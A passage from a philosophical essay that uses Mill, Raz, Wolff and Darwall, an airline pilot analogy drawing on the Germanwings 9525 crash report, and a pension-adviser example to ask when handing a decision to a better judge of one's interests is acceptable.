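# Deferring to a better judge of one's own interests: when handing over a decision is acceptable and when it is not

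## The argument for deferring to a better judge

Deferring to a better judge means letting someone else decide a question about one's own life, on the grounds that they are more likely to get it right. People do this daily with mechanics, accountants and friends who know the city. The practice interests philosophers because it can bring two common convictions into conflict: that people should get what is good for them, and that adults should run their own lives. The two usually favour the same course, since most adults look after themselves reasonably well. They conflict when there is a superior judge, meaning a person, institution or machine that identifies what serves someone's interests more reliably than that person does. A person's interests here are whatever is good for her, whether or not she wants it.

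An unusually plain statement of the case for deference appears in an online comment thread from 2026. The readers were arguing about Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live under benevolent machine intelligences called Minds. One reader had always thought of freedom as having instrumental value, which is value as a means to something else. Freedom was extremely useful, the reader allowed, and nobody should give it up in practice. But at the limit, if something really did know the reader's wants better than the reader did, deferring to it looked like the right move. Another reader objected that humans could never hold a Mind to account, and the reply was that airline passengers are glad to leave the flying to the pilot. A comment thread is weak evidence of anything except what some readers think, but the reasoning in this one is easy to lay out:

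1. Freedom to choose is valuable to a person only because it lets her get what is good for her and avoid what is bad for her.
2. This judge, choosing for her, would get her more of what is good for her than she gets by choosing for herself.
3. So by keeping the choice she gives up some good and gains nothing in return.
4. So she should let the judge decide.

A better judge of a person's interests will get her more of what is good for her only if it also cares about those interests, or at least acts as if it did, and can carry out its decisions. A con artist, for example, often understands his victim's interests better than the victim does but doesn't serve them.

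### What a judge might know better

"Knows better" can mean three different things. Suppose Ruth is looking for a flat. She wants a short journey to work, and the letting agent knows that the bus she is counting on stops running in March. In the first sense, he knows better than she does how to get what she wants.

Ruth's brother claims to know better than she does what she wants. She says she wants a garden, but he has watched her neglect two gardens and spend every free evening in cafés, and he would bet that she would rather live above a noisy street. Strictly, his claim is about her informed wants, meaning what she would prefer with full information and clear thought, since what she prefers now is a garden.

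Suppose Ruth considers all of this and still chooses a remote cottage, because solitude matters more to her than company or convenience. Her aunt thinks solitude is bad for Ruth even if Ruth values it, and claims to know better than Ruth does what is good for her.

These claims call for different evidence. Ruth can check the agent's claim against the timetable. She can check her brother's by living above the café for a while and seeing whether she likes it, though this test is less reliable because people also come to like what they have. It is hard to say what would count against the aunt's claim, because if Ruth protests, the aunt can treat the protest as a sign of how much the solitude has affected her. So a judge's long record of being right about bus times is poor evidence that it is right about whether living in a cottage would be good for Ruth.

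The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry draws a similar line between weak paternalists, who would interfere only to correct a person's choice of means, and strong paternalists, who would also interfere to correct her ends. In its example, a man is about to jump out of a window. If he believes he will float gently to the ground, the weak paternalist may restrain him. If he is jumping because he thinks spontaneity is important, only the strong paternalist may. Ruth's brother falls between the two, because he accepts her ends but disputes what she says they are.

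Commenters in the thread conflate these senses. The opening comment is about a machine that knows what the reader wants, while a later comment on the same side is about what is best for the reader. Many people would accept help with getting what they want but be reluctant to accept help with deciding what is best for them.

### Mill's presumption

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason for doubting that outsiders are often better judges of a person's interests than she is. He argued that she cares more about her own well-being than anyone else does, and that other people's interest in it is trifling by comparison unless they are strongly attached to her. Even the most ordinary person also has far better means of knowing her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can have. Society has to rely on general presumptions about what suits people, and these may be false,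 or true in general but wrong for her. Mill concluded that others may offer her reasons, and even press them on her, but that she has the final say in what concerns only herself.

This is a generalisation, and Mill's wording shows where to look for exceptions. In his remark about attachment, he concedes that a parent or spouse may care a great deal. His claim about knowledge covers a person's feelings and circumstances, but many decisions depend on other things. In his famous example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism retells, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge. A passer-by who shares no language with him may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. People may also fail to use the means of knowledge they have, and can misread their own moods for years.

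Mill exempted children from his principle of liberty. He also exempted societies he regarded as backward, where he thought despotism was legitimate if the despot aimed to improve the people and succeeded. The second exemption is a reason to worry about how readily those in power find other people unfit to judge for themselves.

In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin found two arguments in Mill, one from utility and one from the absolute value of free choice. On his reading, the argument from utility can establish only a presumption against interference, never an absolute ban, and even the argument from free choice allows some kinds of paternalism. If he is right, nobody can dismiss a particular judge just by citing the general rule against interference. Someone who meets a judge with a good record and evident goodwill has to assess that judge individually.

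Mill's principle is also about compulsion. It forbids other people to force a flat on Ruth for her own good, but it does not stop her from asking her brother to pick one. Mill's refusal to let people sell themselves into slavery concerns a much more extreme bargain. So Ruth is free to hand over the choice, though Mill's presumption is still relevant to whether doing so would be wise.

### What freedom is good for

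For the argument to work, freedom must have instrumental value and nothing more. If choosing also has final value, which is value for its own sake, then Ruth loses something whenever someone else picks her flat, even if he picks perfectly. How much this matters depends on the size of the loss. Write $g$ for the extra good that the judge's choice would bring her, and $f$ for the final value of her making the choice herself. On this simple picture she does better by deferring whenever

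$$g > f$$

The reader in the comment thread sets $f$ at zero, so any gain from deferring is enough to justify it. Someone who gives $f$ a modest positive value will still hand over decisions where the judge's advantage is large, but will keep those where it is slight. Final value therefore increases the advantage a judge must have, but does not rule out deference.

$f$ would need something like unlimited weight to rule it out. Views in the tradition of Immanuel Kant often come close to giving $f$ that much weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism, Kantians hold that denying an adult her own decisions, however mistaken, treats her as a mere means to her own good. But this objection is to overriding people, so it is less clear what a Kantian should say when Ruth hands over the choice freely.

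Another way to make room for freedom is to count self-direction among a person's interests. The same entry points out that a person's good might include respect for her as an independent agent, or a right to make her own decisions, as well as things like health and income. Whether she is better off after someone decides for her then depends partly on values, so measuring her health and income can't settle it. A judge that knew all of Ruth's interests would know about this one too, and would hand some decisions back to her. Ruth might welcome that, though the judge would still be choosing which decisions she got to make.

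Mill gave a further reason to doubt the argument, which applies even if freedom has no final value. He argued that perception, judgement and self-control develop only through use, as muscles do, and that people use them when they make choices. Even if someone guided Ruth well and kept her from harm, she would end up with weaker judgement than if she had chosen for herself. Freedom is here a means to something the judge cannot give her by choosing for her, so it does not follow that she gains nothing by keeping the choice. It is uncertain how many decisions this applies to, because some, such as choosing a boiler, probably do little to develop anyone's character.

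In his best-known line on the subject, Mill wrote that a person of tolerable sense and experience does best to live in his own way "because it is his own mode", whatever the merits of that way in itself. This sounds as if Mill valued living in one's own way for its own sake. Yet soon afterwards he compares a life to a coat, which fits only if the tailor has made it to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from. If living in one's own way matters only because such a life suits the person, someone else who knew that person well enough could choose it for him.

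### Advice, deference, delegation, authority and paternalism

Even if the premises hold, "let the judge decide" could describe several arrangements, and they ask very different things of Ruth.

Taking advice is the weakest form of reliance on someone else's judgement, because the person still weighs the question herself. When a neighbour tells Ruth that the boiler in the flat is old, she weighs this against the low rent and takes the flat anyway. Deference is stronger, because the other person's judgement replaces her own. Ruth asks a surveyor whether the crack in the wall is dangerous, he says no, and she stops worrying about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) describes experts in this role as theoretical authorities, who give others reasons to believe something, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient.

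A person delegates a decision when she knowingly gives someone else the power to make it, within limits she has accepted. For example, before a year abroad, Ruth lets an agent choose a tenant for her flat, for at least the rent she has set. Delegation is different from loss of control, in which a person can no longer direct, correct or take back a decision, whether or not she agreed to that. If the agent changes the locks and stops answering letters, Ruth has lost control of her flat, even though she signed the original contract.

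Authority is a right to make decisions that others have a duty to follow. The encyclopedia's example is a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A driver on an empty road may be sure that 65 would be safe, but still has a duty to keep to 55 if the limit comes from a legitimate authority. Most theorists think this duty comes from who issued the directive, whatever it requires. The philosopher Joseph Raz added that such a directive pre-empts some of the driver's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them rather than merely being weighed against them.

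Paternalism differs from handing over a decision because the person affected has not consented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism gives three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because it believes this will promote the other's welfare, values or good. A law that makes unwilling motorcyclists wear helmets meets all three if the riders' own safety is the only reason for it. One borderline case is an employer who enrols staff in a pension by default but lets them leave easily, which steers them without removing any option.

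Superior judgement supports some of these arrangements much more strongly than others. It is an excellent reason to listen to advice, and often a good reason to defer on a question of fact. To delegate, Ruth also needs some assurance about what the agent will do with the power. Authority requires still more, since being right about the crack does not give the surveyor a right to order her out of the flat. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume thought that a state has authority so long as it secures enough peace and public benefit, but most theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority, set more demanding conditions. Paternalism requires a reason to override a refusal. The numbered argument provides no such reason, because its conclusion is about what a person should do, not what the judge may do if that person refuses.

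### How cases differ

An index fund manager, a surgeon and a machine that governs may all be better judges of a person's interests than that person is, but few people would give all three the same powers. The most important differences are how much better their judgement is, whether they share the person's aims, how much they get to decide, whether the person consented, whether the person can take the decision back, and whether they can be held accountable.

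Superior judgement varies in degree and in whether it concerns means, wants or interests. A judge may know exactly what would be good for Ruth but not share her aims, because the judge is working for someone else. The scope of a delegation is the range of decisions it covers and how long it lasts. A one-year power to choose a tenant is narrow, while a permanent power to decide where Ruth lives, whom she marries and what she learns about the alternatives would be broad, even if the same agent held it.

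Consent is harder to identify than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority recounts Hume's example of a man who has been carried aboard a ship against his will and can escape the captain's commands only by jumping into a stormy sea. Hume denied that the man consents by staying aboard. Defenders of consent reply that people often bind themselves to avoid something terrible, as soldiers do when they promise to lay down their arms in return for their safety. This reply shows that a promise made under pressure can still be binding, but it gives less support to the captain's authority, because the man never promised to obey him.

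Revocability is the delegator's real ability to take the decision back. A right to dismiss the agent does little to protect Ruth if she cannot tell when he is doing badly, or cannot manage without him. Accountability means that others can question, sanction or remove the delegate. It can protect Ruth even when she cannot protect herself, since a court or a licensing board can act while she is abroad or under anaesthetic. Where both are missing, philosophers speak of domination, meaning that a person is subject to another's power to interfere at will. The power need not be used, so even a perfectly kind judge could dominate Ruth in this sense.

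## The airline passenger and the pilot

The commenter who brought up airline pilots in the 2026 thread acknowledged that a pilot can fly passengers anywhere, crash into a mountain or cut off the oxygen, and that during the flight a passenger is in some sense the pilot's "pet". The commenter was content with this because the pilot flies better than the passengers would. Another reader replied that the pilot's power is temporary and that she remains answerable to other people. A pilot who cut off the oxygen would face an investigation and perhaps prison, and the passengers or their heirs could sue. Someone else asked whether anyone would want to be a permanent passenger on another person's ride.

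The word "pet" suggests a much larger transfer of control than a passenger makes. Suppose Ruth flies to Lisbon. She decides whether to travel, where to go, on what day and with which airline, and she could take the train instead. Once the doors close, she cannot get off and has no say over the route, the height, the speed or whether to land early somewhere else. The pilot's control over the aircraft is close to total, but it ends with the flight. A dog's owner decides, for the dog's whole life, what it eats, where it sleeps and whether it has puppies.

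### The captain's final authority

Under the current American rule, eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. On an airliner, this is normally the captain. In an emergency that needs immediate action, she may break the flying rules as far as the emergency requires, but she must explain why in writing if the regulator asks. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, compares her powers to those of a ship's captain in the days of sail.

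According to AIN (2018), an aviation trade publication, the rule has hardly changed since the 1930s, and the need for a commander arose with flying boats such as the Pan Am Clippers, which carried several crew members. So the original problem was which crew member should be in charge. The general rule does not mention passengers. Under GPO (2013), the US government's printed edition of the rules for airlines, the captain is responsible for the passengers' safety and has full authority over the rest of the crew in flight, "without limitation". A dispatcher on the ground can still cancel or replan a flight that he thinks cannot continue safely.

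Very few passengers have read any of this, which raises the question of what Ruth agrees to when she buys a ticket. She knows that someone else will fly the plane and that she cannot leave halfway, and she had other ways of getting to Lisbon. Hume's man could not leave his ship halfway either, but he was carried aboard asleep and had no such choice. Ruth's decision seems to count as delegation, but to an airline rather than a particular person. She does not know who the pilot is, could not judge the pilot's flying if she did, and gets nothing like the explanation of risks that a surgeon would owe her before an operation.

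An aircraft can follow only one course at a time, and someone has to be able to choose it quickly. This explains the captain's authority better than the ticket does. The ticket can't be the whole basis, because the captain also decides for the two-year-old in the next row, who has agreed to nothing. Ruth's consent does explain why she has no complaint about being under that authority this afternoon.

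### Why passengers can trust a stranger

Ruth cannot assess the pilot, so she relies on people who can. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by the BEA, the French air-accident investigators, on the crash of Germanwings flight 9525, describes in detail how pilots are selected and checked. In 2008 Lufthansa, Germanwings' parent company, selected 384 of 6,530 applicants for pilot training, using tests of reasoning, interpersonal skills and personality. Trainees then need a licence, a qualification for the type of aircraft and a medical certificate, which pilots in their twenties must renew every year. Examiners keep checking their flying after that.

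An airliner also has a second pilot. Under the "1% rule", doctors who certify pilots accept roughly a 1% chance per year that a pilot will be suddenly incapacitated, because they assume a colleague can take over. In 2025, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that current technology could not yet make an airliner with one pilot as safe as one with two.

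The pilot's own life also depends on the landing. Few experts share their clients' risks so completely. A surgeon, for example, is not physically harmed when an operation fails. The pilot therefore does not have to care about Ruth in particular to have a strong reason to get her to Lisbon safely.

If something goes wrong, BEA investigators look for the causes in order to make flying safer, and judges decide blame and liability.

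### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 an Airbus A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. The BEA reconstructed the flight from its recorders. Half an hour after take-off, with the plane cruising at 38,000 feet, the captain left the radio to the co-pilot and went into the cabin. Less than half a minute after the door closed, with the plane heading for the Alps, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, its lowest setting.

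Controllers in Marseille called the plane eleven times and the French air defence called three times, but nobody answered. About four minutes after the captain had left the cockpit, the buzzer for requesting entry sounded. Interphone calls followed, then knocking and, in the last two minutes, violent blows on the door. The plane hit the mountainside about ten minutes after the descent began, and everyone on board died.

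After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that could withstand small-arms fire. In case the pilots pass out, someone outside can enter an emergency code on a keypad, and if nobody in the cockpit reacts within 15 seconds, the door unlocks for five seconds. But a person inside can cancel this by moving a switch to "lock", which also disables the keypad for five minutes, and can do this repeatedly. Without that switch, a hijacker who had forced the code out of a flight attendant could enter the cockpit. The investigators wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." The mechanism had no way of distinguishing a pilot who was keeping out a hijacker from one who was keeping out the captain.

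Under a rule like the American one, the captain had final authority over the aircraft throughout, but he could not use it because the co-pilot had the controls. A rule about who may decide protects passengers only if someone can stop a person who breaks it.

Most of the safeguards that Ruth relies on were in place that morning. The co-pilot had passed selection, examiners rated his flying above standard, and none of the pilots investigators interviewed had worried about his behaviour. After he had a severe depression in 2008 and 2009, his medical certificate carried a condition that would make it invalid if he relapsed. In December 2014 he began to have symptoms that may have been signs of psychotic depression. The system depended on pilots to report such changes between annual examinations, and he did not. Two weeks before the crash, a physician diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended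 hospital treatment. None of his doctors told the authorities. German doctors could face up to a year in prison for breaking confidentiality, and they had no clear guidance on when public safety justified it.

He had reasons to keep quiet. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and his insurance would have paid roughly what the training cost him but would not have replaced his income. The BEA also questioned whether self-reporting makes sense at all when the illness may damage the judgement a pilot needs to report it.

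Flight 9525 is weak evidence against trusting pilots. The BEA searched records back to 1980 and found 12 other cases in which a crew member had crashed a plane on purpose, may have done so, or had endangered a flight because of a mental disorder. It suspected that airlines and crews under-report such events, but even several times that number would be tiny compared with the number of flights. Ruth would be in far more danger if she flew the plane herself. The crash does show that a pilot's skill reveals little about his aims, since the co-pilot could fly well. A pilot's own wish to survive normally protects passengers too, but the co-pilot had lost that wish, and the other pilot was locked out of the cockpit. The BEA argued that the 1% rule should not apply to mental disorders that might lead to a deliberate crash, because the other pilot often cannot prevent one. It suggested a target at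 least a hundred times stricter but admitted that this might be hard to reach.

### Who must be in the cockpit now

Three days after the crash, EASA (2015) temporarily recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or find an equivalent safeguard. In practice, a flight attendant steps in when a pilot goes to the toilet. The attendant can open the door, and the BEA thought that another person's presence might also break a suicidal pilot's narrow focus, though it did not think this would remove the risk. In crashes in Japan in 1982 and Morocco in 1994, the second pilot was in the cockpit and still could not stop the captain. The 1999 crash of EgyptAir flight 990 may be another example. American investigators found that a relief co-pilot had held the nose down while the captain tried to pull it up. Egyptian investigators denied that he did so deliberately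 and pointed to a possible mechanical fault (The Free Press Journal, *EgyptAir And Germanwings Crashes Exposed Cockpit Risk*, 2026).

In July 2016 EASA replaced its recommendation with a weaker one and left the decision to each airline. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported a spokesman's summary of the questions airlines should ask themselves, beginning with "how well do you know your crew". That is a strange test after flight 9525, because the co-pilot's colleagues had noticed nothing.

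EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) reinstated the recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit on 18 May. This time the agency was mainly concerned that a pilot left alone might pass out, and it judged that airlines' two-person policies had not created greater risks than the one they removed. The policy is still not compulsory in Europe. It does not apply to flights with fewer than two cabin crew or to cockpits without a spare seat, and national authorities may accept another arrangement if the airline shows it is equally safe. EASA lists the United States, China and Japan among the places where two people are mandatory.

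Nobody has solved the problem of the cockpit door. The BEA considered fingerprint locks, keys for the pilots, and moving the toilet inside the secure area, but recommended none of them because it still regarded attacks from the cabin as the greater threat. It mainly recommended closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and some income protection for pilots who can no longer fly.

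### Changing the flight one condition at a time

The pilot analogy supports deference in other cases only to the extent that they resemble Ruth's flight. One way to find its limits is to change the flight a little at a time and see when her position stops being acceptable.

Suppose the pilot knows that Ruth finds weddings miserable and would have a lovely weekend in Porto, so he lands there instead. He may be right about the weekend, but he has still done something outrageous. If he had landed in Porto because of fog in Lisbon, Ruth would have missed the same wedding and had no complaint against him. She left it to him to get her to Lisbon safely, which includes avoiding fog. She did not ask him whether she should go to Lisbon, and nobody has tested his judgment on such questions.

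Conn (2017) draws the same contrast with cars in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* Most people let Google Maps pick the route, and many look forward to a car that drives itself, but they would be less willing to let the car pick the destination. It might infer that its passenger wants to eat, but she usually has a particular restaurant in mind.

The line between route and destination is blurry because most destinations are a means to something else. Ruth goes to Lisbon to see her friend married. If she asks a car to take her somewhere nice for dinner, the car chooses where she ends up, and she has no reason to object. Whether she can object depends on which questions she has already settled. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Conn interviewed, similarly thought that people do not mind machines making decisions as long as people have chosen which ones. The operator of a walking robot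 can leave every footstep to the robot, provided the steps do not conflict with a higher command.

Greene also pointed out that an employer who tells someone to sort out a problem does not add that they mustn't murder anyone or spend all the company's money. Once a machine can act on such an open instruction, he asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" Ruth does not have this problem with her pilot, because aviation law, training and manuals already cover most of what she leaves unsaid.

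Making the flight longer matters less at first. Twelve hours is only tedious, and people sign on for months in submarines and polar stations under a commander they cannot walk away from. But over months a pilot who formally controls nothing except the aircraft comes to control Ruth's meals, her sleep, her news of home and whether she sees her mother again. A longer delegation tends to become a wider one. Ruth may also change her mind about Lisbon. And the risk that something goes wrong with the pilot keeps adding up. If the chance in any one year is $p$, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $n$ years is

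$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At the 1% annual risk of incapacity that medical examiners tolerate, a pilot has about a 40% chance of being incapacitated at least once in fifty years. Ruth can ignore that risk for an afternoon, but she should not ignore it for a lifetime unless someone can replace the pilot. The submariners have a set date for going home. The arrangement probably stops being acceptable when there is no such date or when the pilot sets it.

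Ruth's inability to get out in mid-air is a weak objection. She cannot take back her decision for two hours, but she loses little by this, since getting out would kill her and taking the controls might kill everyone. She depends on being able to refuse to board and to leave after landing. A man the police are deporting on the same flight is as safe as she is, but he has delegated nothing. If the pilot kept the doors shut in Lisbon until he thought Ruth was ready for the wedding, he would be detaining her, even if his judgment about her readiness were good.

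The commenter who accepted being the pilot's pet still allowed that passengers might want to grab the controls if the pilot's goals had moved far enough from their own. That exception is of little use if passengers can't get into the cockpit. On flight 9525, even the captain, who knew how to fly the plane, was locked out.

Accountability is harder to judge, because it did not protect the people on flight 9525. Prison and lawsuits do not deter someone who expects to die. Lawsuits can also be slow to provide answers. On 6 October 2026, more than eleven years after the crash, relatives of the victims lost a new claim for damages in a court in Braunschweig. According to *Germanwings-Prozess* (2026), they wanted to know whether anyone could have prevented the crash and whether flying is safer today, and were not seeking money or blame.

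Suppose Ruth's pilot is superb but nobody may question, sue or dismiss her. Ruth might still sensibly take a single flight, as people take lifts from friends of friends, though anyone who objects to domination as such will dislike even that. But she would struggle to find out that the pilot was superb. Passengers have good reason to think that airline pilots are competent because examiners test them and investigators publish what went wrong, including any failures in the examinations. Without these checks, Ruth would have only the pilot's word and the fact that nothing had gone wrong so far. She could reasonably accept that for one trip if she had good evidence from elsewhere, but a whole airline of such pilots would be unacceptable, because nobody would learn from the crashes or remove the pilots who caused them.

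The commenter who replied in the thread also described a cruder check than courts. Every human being has to sleep, and the others outnumber him. In March 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight from New York to Las Vegas began to talk incoherently about religion and then left the cockpit. The BEA recounts that the first officer let in an off-duty captain to help fly. When the sick captain tried to get back in, the first officer asked over the loudspeaker for people to restrain him. Several passengers did, and they were still holding him down when the plane landed in Texas. On flight 9525, the 149 other people on board could not restrain the co-pilot because he had locked the cockpit door.

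## The investor and the expert adviser

Ruth cannot take over from the pilot, so she never has to decide whether to overrule him, but she faces that decision all the time with her savings. Suppose she inherits some money and hires an adviser who knows far more about pensions than she does. He recommends a plan, which takes effect only if she signs it. Assume that he is honest and wants only what she wants, since advisers with other aims, such as earning a commission, raise a separate problem. If she ignores him, she may well be foolish. But a driver who ignores a lawful speed limit also breaches a duty, even on an empty road. If the adviser's knowledge gave him a right to decide, Ruth would breach a duty by not signing.

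### Wolff on obeying

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that a person obeys an authority only if she does what he tells her because he tells her to. If he persuades her, she is acting on his argument, which a friend or her own conscience might have supplied, and if he is pointing a gun at her, she is acting out of fear.

Wolff thought that every sane adult has a duty to take responsibility for her actions, which includes gathering knowledge, examining her motives and making the final decision herself. He called a person who does this autonomous. She can learn about her obligations from other people, but only by following their arguments and seeing that they work, as a mathematician learns from colleagues, and not by taking their word, as readers take an explorer's word about places they will never see. An autonomous person may do what someone else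 tells her, but never because he told her to.

His example is a sinking ship. The captain gives orders about the lifeboats, everyone else obeys, and an autonomous passenger goes along with them because confusion would do more harm. She would do the same, for the same reasons, if an ordinary passenger had started shouting orders and people had happened to follow him. She complies without acknowledging that the captain has any authority over her.

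Wolff treated doctors differently. He wrote that when he puts himself in his doctor's hands, he commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, but only where his health is concerned. Although he called autonomy a person's primary obligation, he thought giving it up in this way was obviously reasonable, and he even wondered whether it is ever reasonable not to in a world with so much technical expertise. In politics, however, he thought American citizens had to learn enough science to reach their own view of nuclear policy. This difference is not obviously justified, but one possible reason for it is that the patient asked the doctor for help, whereas the state gives orders to everyone.

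By Wolff's standards, Ruth keeps her autonomy if she works through the adviser's reasoning and agrees with it. If she signs whatever he sends because he is usually right, she gives up her autonomy over her pension. That may be sensible, but she would still be responsible for what she signed.

### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz thought that anarchists had misunderstood autonomy. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes him as rejecting the idea that an autonomous person must decide every issue on its merits. People can also use their autonomy wisely by recognising that someone else would decide certain matters better. On this view, Ruth still relies on her own judgement when she follows the adviser, because she used it to choose him, just as she might use it when deciding to rely on a calculator.

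Raz called his theory the service conception because he thought authorities exist to serve the people under them, by helping them do what they already have reason to do. According to its dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the person who receives them. In Ruth's case, these include her age, her debts, her dislike of risk and her hope of retiring at 62. The needs of her adviser's firm are not among these reasons, so he should not tell her to buy a fund just to bring the firm business.

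Under the normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other person will probably do better, by the reasons that apply to her, if she accepts his directives as binding than if she tries to work out what to do herself. The same person can therefore have authority over some people and not others. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, imagines a doctor, Eboo, who is an authority on medicines for Andy, a patient who knows nothing about them. Eboo may also be an authority for Dave, a slightly better doctor, if Dave is ill and too upset to judge his own case. An investor who knows more than her adviser but panics whenever prices fall is in Dave's position.

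The pre-emption thesis is Raz's claim that a directive replaces some of a person's own reasons. In Hershovitz's example, Mary tells her son Patrick to wash the dishes. Her order is a reason to wash them and also a reason not to act on some of his other reasons. Raz called the second kind of reason exclusionary. Patrick might weigh a friend's request for help with the groceries against a game of tennis, but Mary doesn't want him to weigh her order that way. He can still think about tennis, or think the order silly, as long as he washes the dishes. Similarly, Ruth can think that bank shares look cheap, as long as this doesn't determine what she buys. Her adviser has already considered the price of bank shares, so she would be counting it twice if she added it to his recommendation.

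Finally, the independence condition limits deference to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Hershovitz reports that Raz thought some people might do better if the government chose their careers, but that it would still have no right to choose them. Raz also exempted the choice of friends. In the earlier comparison of $g$, the gain from a better choice, with $f$, the final value of choosing for oneself, $f$ is close to zero for pension funds and very large for friends. Ruth should probably decide for herself whether to put the money into her sister's bakery instead. The boundary isn't sharp, though, because an adviser cannot pick a fund without assuming something about when she will retire.

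### When overriding him pays

Suppose Ruth faces 100 choices between pension plans over the years. Her adviser picks the best plan in 85 of them, while Ruth would pick it in 60 if she chose alone. She follows him in 80 cases and overrides him in 20, presumably the ones where she feels surest that he is wrong. These invented figures show how someone can do worse by overruling an adviser who makes plenty of mistakes.

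| | Cases | Adviser right | Ruth right |
|---|---|---|---|
| She follows him | 80 | 73 | 55 |
| She overrides him | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 60 |

She gets the best plan 73 times by following him and 5 times by overriding him, which makes 78. This is much better than she would have done alone but worse than the 85 she would have had by always following him. If he is right in $h$ of the cases where she overrides him, and she is right in $s$ of them, her total is

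$$85 - h + s$$

so overriding pays only when $s$ is larger than $h$. Here $h$ is 12 and $s$ is 5. In the other three cases, neither of them picked the best plan.

Ruth had some sense of when the adviser was more likely to be wrong. He was right in 91% of the cases where she followed him, but only 60% of those where she overrode him. Her mistake was to conclude that her own judgment was better in the cases where she overrode him, when she was right in only 25% of them. She would have done better to ask him to explain his choice or to pay for another opinion, which might also have helped in the three cases where they were both wrong.

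Ruth would do better by overriding the adviser only if she knew something at the time that picked out cases where she is more likely to be right than he is. Feeling sure isn't enough, because she presumably felt sure all 20 times. Nor is knowing that he is wrong in 15 cases out of 100, since she still wouldn't know which ones. But she might notice that he has typed her age as 36 when she is 63, or realise that he doesn't know she will need the cash in spring to buy a flat. If there is time, she should tell him, because he may then recommend something better than either of them had in mind. Raz's theory leaves room for exceptions. Hershovitz notes that on Raz's view a clearly mistaken order might not exclude any of a person's own reasons. The wrong age is a clear mistake, since Ruth can spot it without redoing the adviser's work.

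Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, doubts that people normally need to let an expert's view pre-empt their own. He argues that Ruth should give the adviser's opinion great weight but keep the last word, if she can get the benefits of his skill that way, because nobody has a greater interest in her doing well than she has. He cites cancer patients who check their doctors' advice against the latest research, which he thinks is sensible when the doctor is a generalist who cannot keep up with it. But he accepts that a patient who cannot evaluate the advice at all might make a disastrous mistake by second-guessing it, and that how many people are in that position is an empirical question.

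Ruth gave the adviser's opinion great weight, following him four times out of five, but she still lost seven good plans. If she had overridden him only in the five cases where she was right, she would have ended up with 90. Himma's policy works better than Raz's when people can tell which of their disagreements with an expert to act on, and worse when they can't. I suspect most investors overrate their ability to tell, but an investor could check hers by keeping a record of her past disagreements.

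### What makes the expert the boss?

Even if Ruth should take the adviser's advice every time, that alone doesn't give him a right to her obedience. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), called the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". His reply to anyone who claims power because they know better is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund granted that some people know better than others, even about politics, but he denied that their knowledge is enough to give them authority over people who could reasonably refuse to accept them as experts.

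*Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) describes an example, much like Ruth's, that the philosopher Stephen Darwall used against Raz. Darwall has good reasons to save for his retirement, and he supposes that he would save better if he followed a financial expert's directives. This seems to satisfy the normal justification thesis. Yet the expert can only advise him, because she has no standing to demand anything of him.

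In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall argues that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. If someone offered Ruth a thousand pounds to believe that the earth is flat, she would have a reason to want to believe it but no evidence that it was true. Similarly, the benefits of obeying the adviser give her a reason to treat him as if he had authority, but they don't show that he has it. Darwall thinks genuine authority involves accountability, so if the adviser had authority over Ruth, she would have to answer to him for ignoring his letter. He can be disappointed or stop working for her, but she owes him only his fee.

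Ruth could give the adviser a claim on her by promising to follow his instructions for a year. But that claim would come from the promise, and a worse adviser could get it in the same way.

Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, agreed that Darwall's expert has no practical authority, but denied that she satisfies his own thesis. Once she has named the best fund and Darwall believes her, he knows as much as she does about which fund to choose, so he gains nothing more by treating her word as an order. Things are different when an instruction settles a question that had no answer before, such as which side of the road to drive on. Raz also took the expert to be saying only which fund Darwall should choose if he invests in a pension. To tell him to invest in one at all, she would have to know about everything else he might do with the money.

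This reply seems to prove more than Raz would want. Andy also knows which medicine to take once Eboo has told him and he believes it, so Eboo's authority seems to disappear as soon as Eboo uses it. If the reply works, most experts are only advisers, and Raz's theory fits traffic laws better than doctors. McBride does not say who is right. Star and Delmas (2011) side with Raz on what they take to be Darwall's strongest criticism, though they prefer a third account of authority. Raz and Darwall do agree that the skill of Ruth's adviser gives him no right to be obeyed.

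### Expert rulers

The best-known political version of the argument from expertise is in Book VI of Plato's *Republic*. Socrates describes a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of the sea. The sailors quarrel over who should steer. None of them has studied navigation, and they threaten to cut to pieces anyone who says it can be taught. They drug the owner or get him drunk, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They dismiss the one true navigator, who studies the stars, the winds and the seasons, as a useless stargazer.

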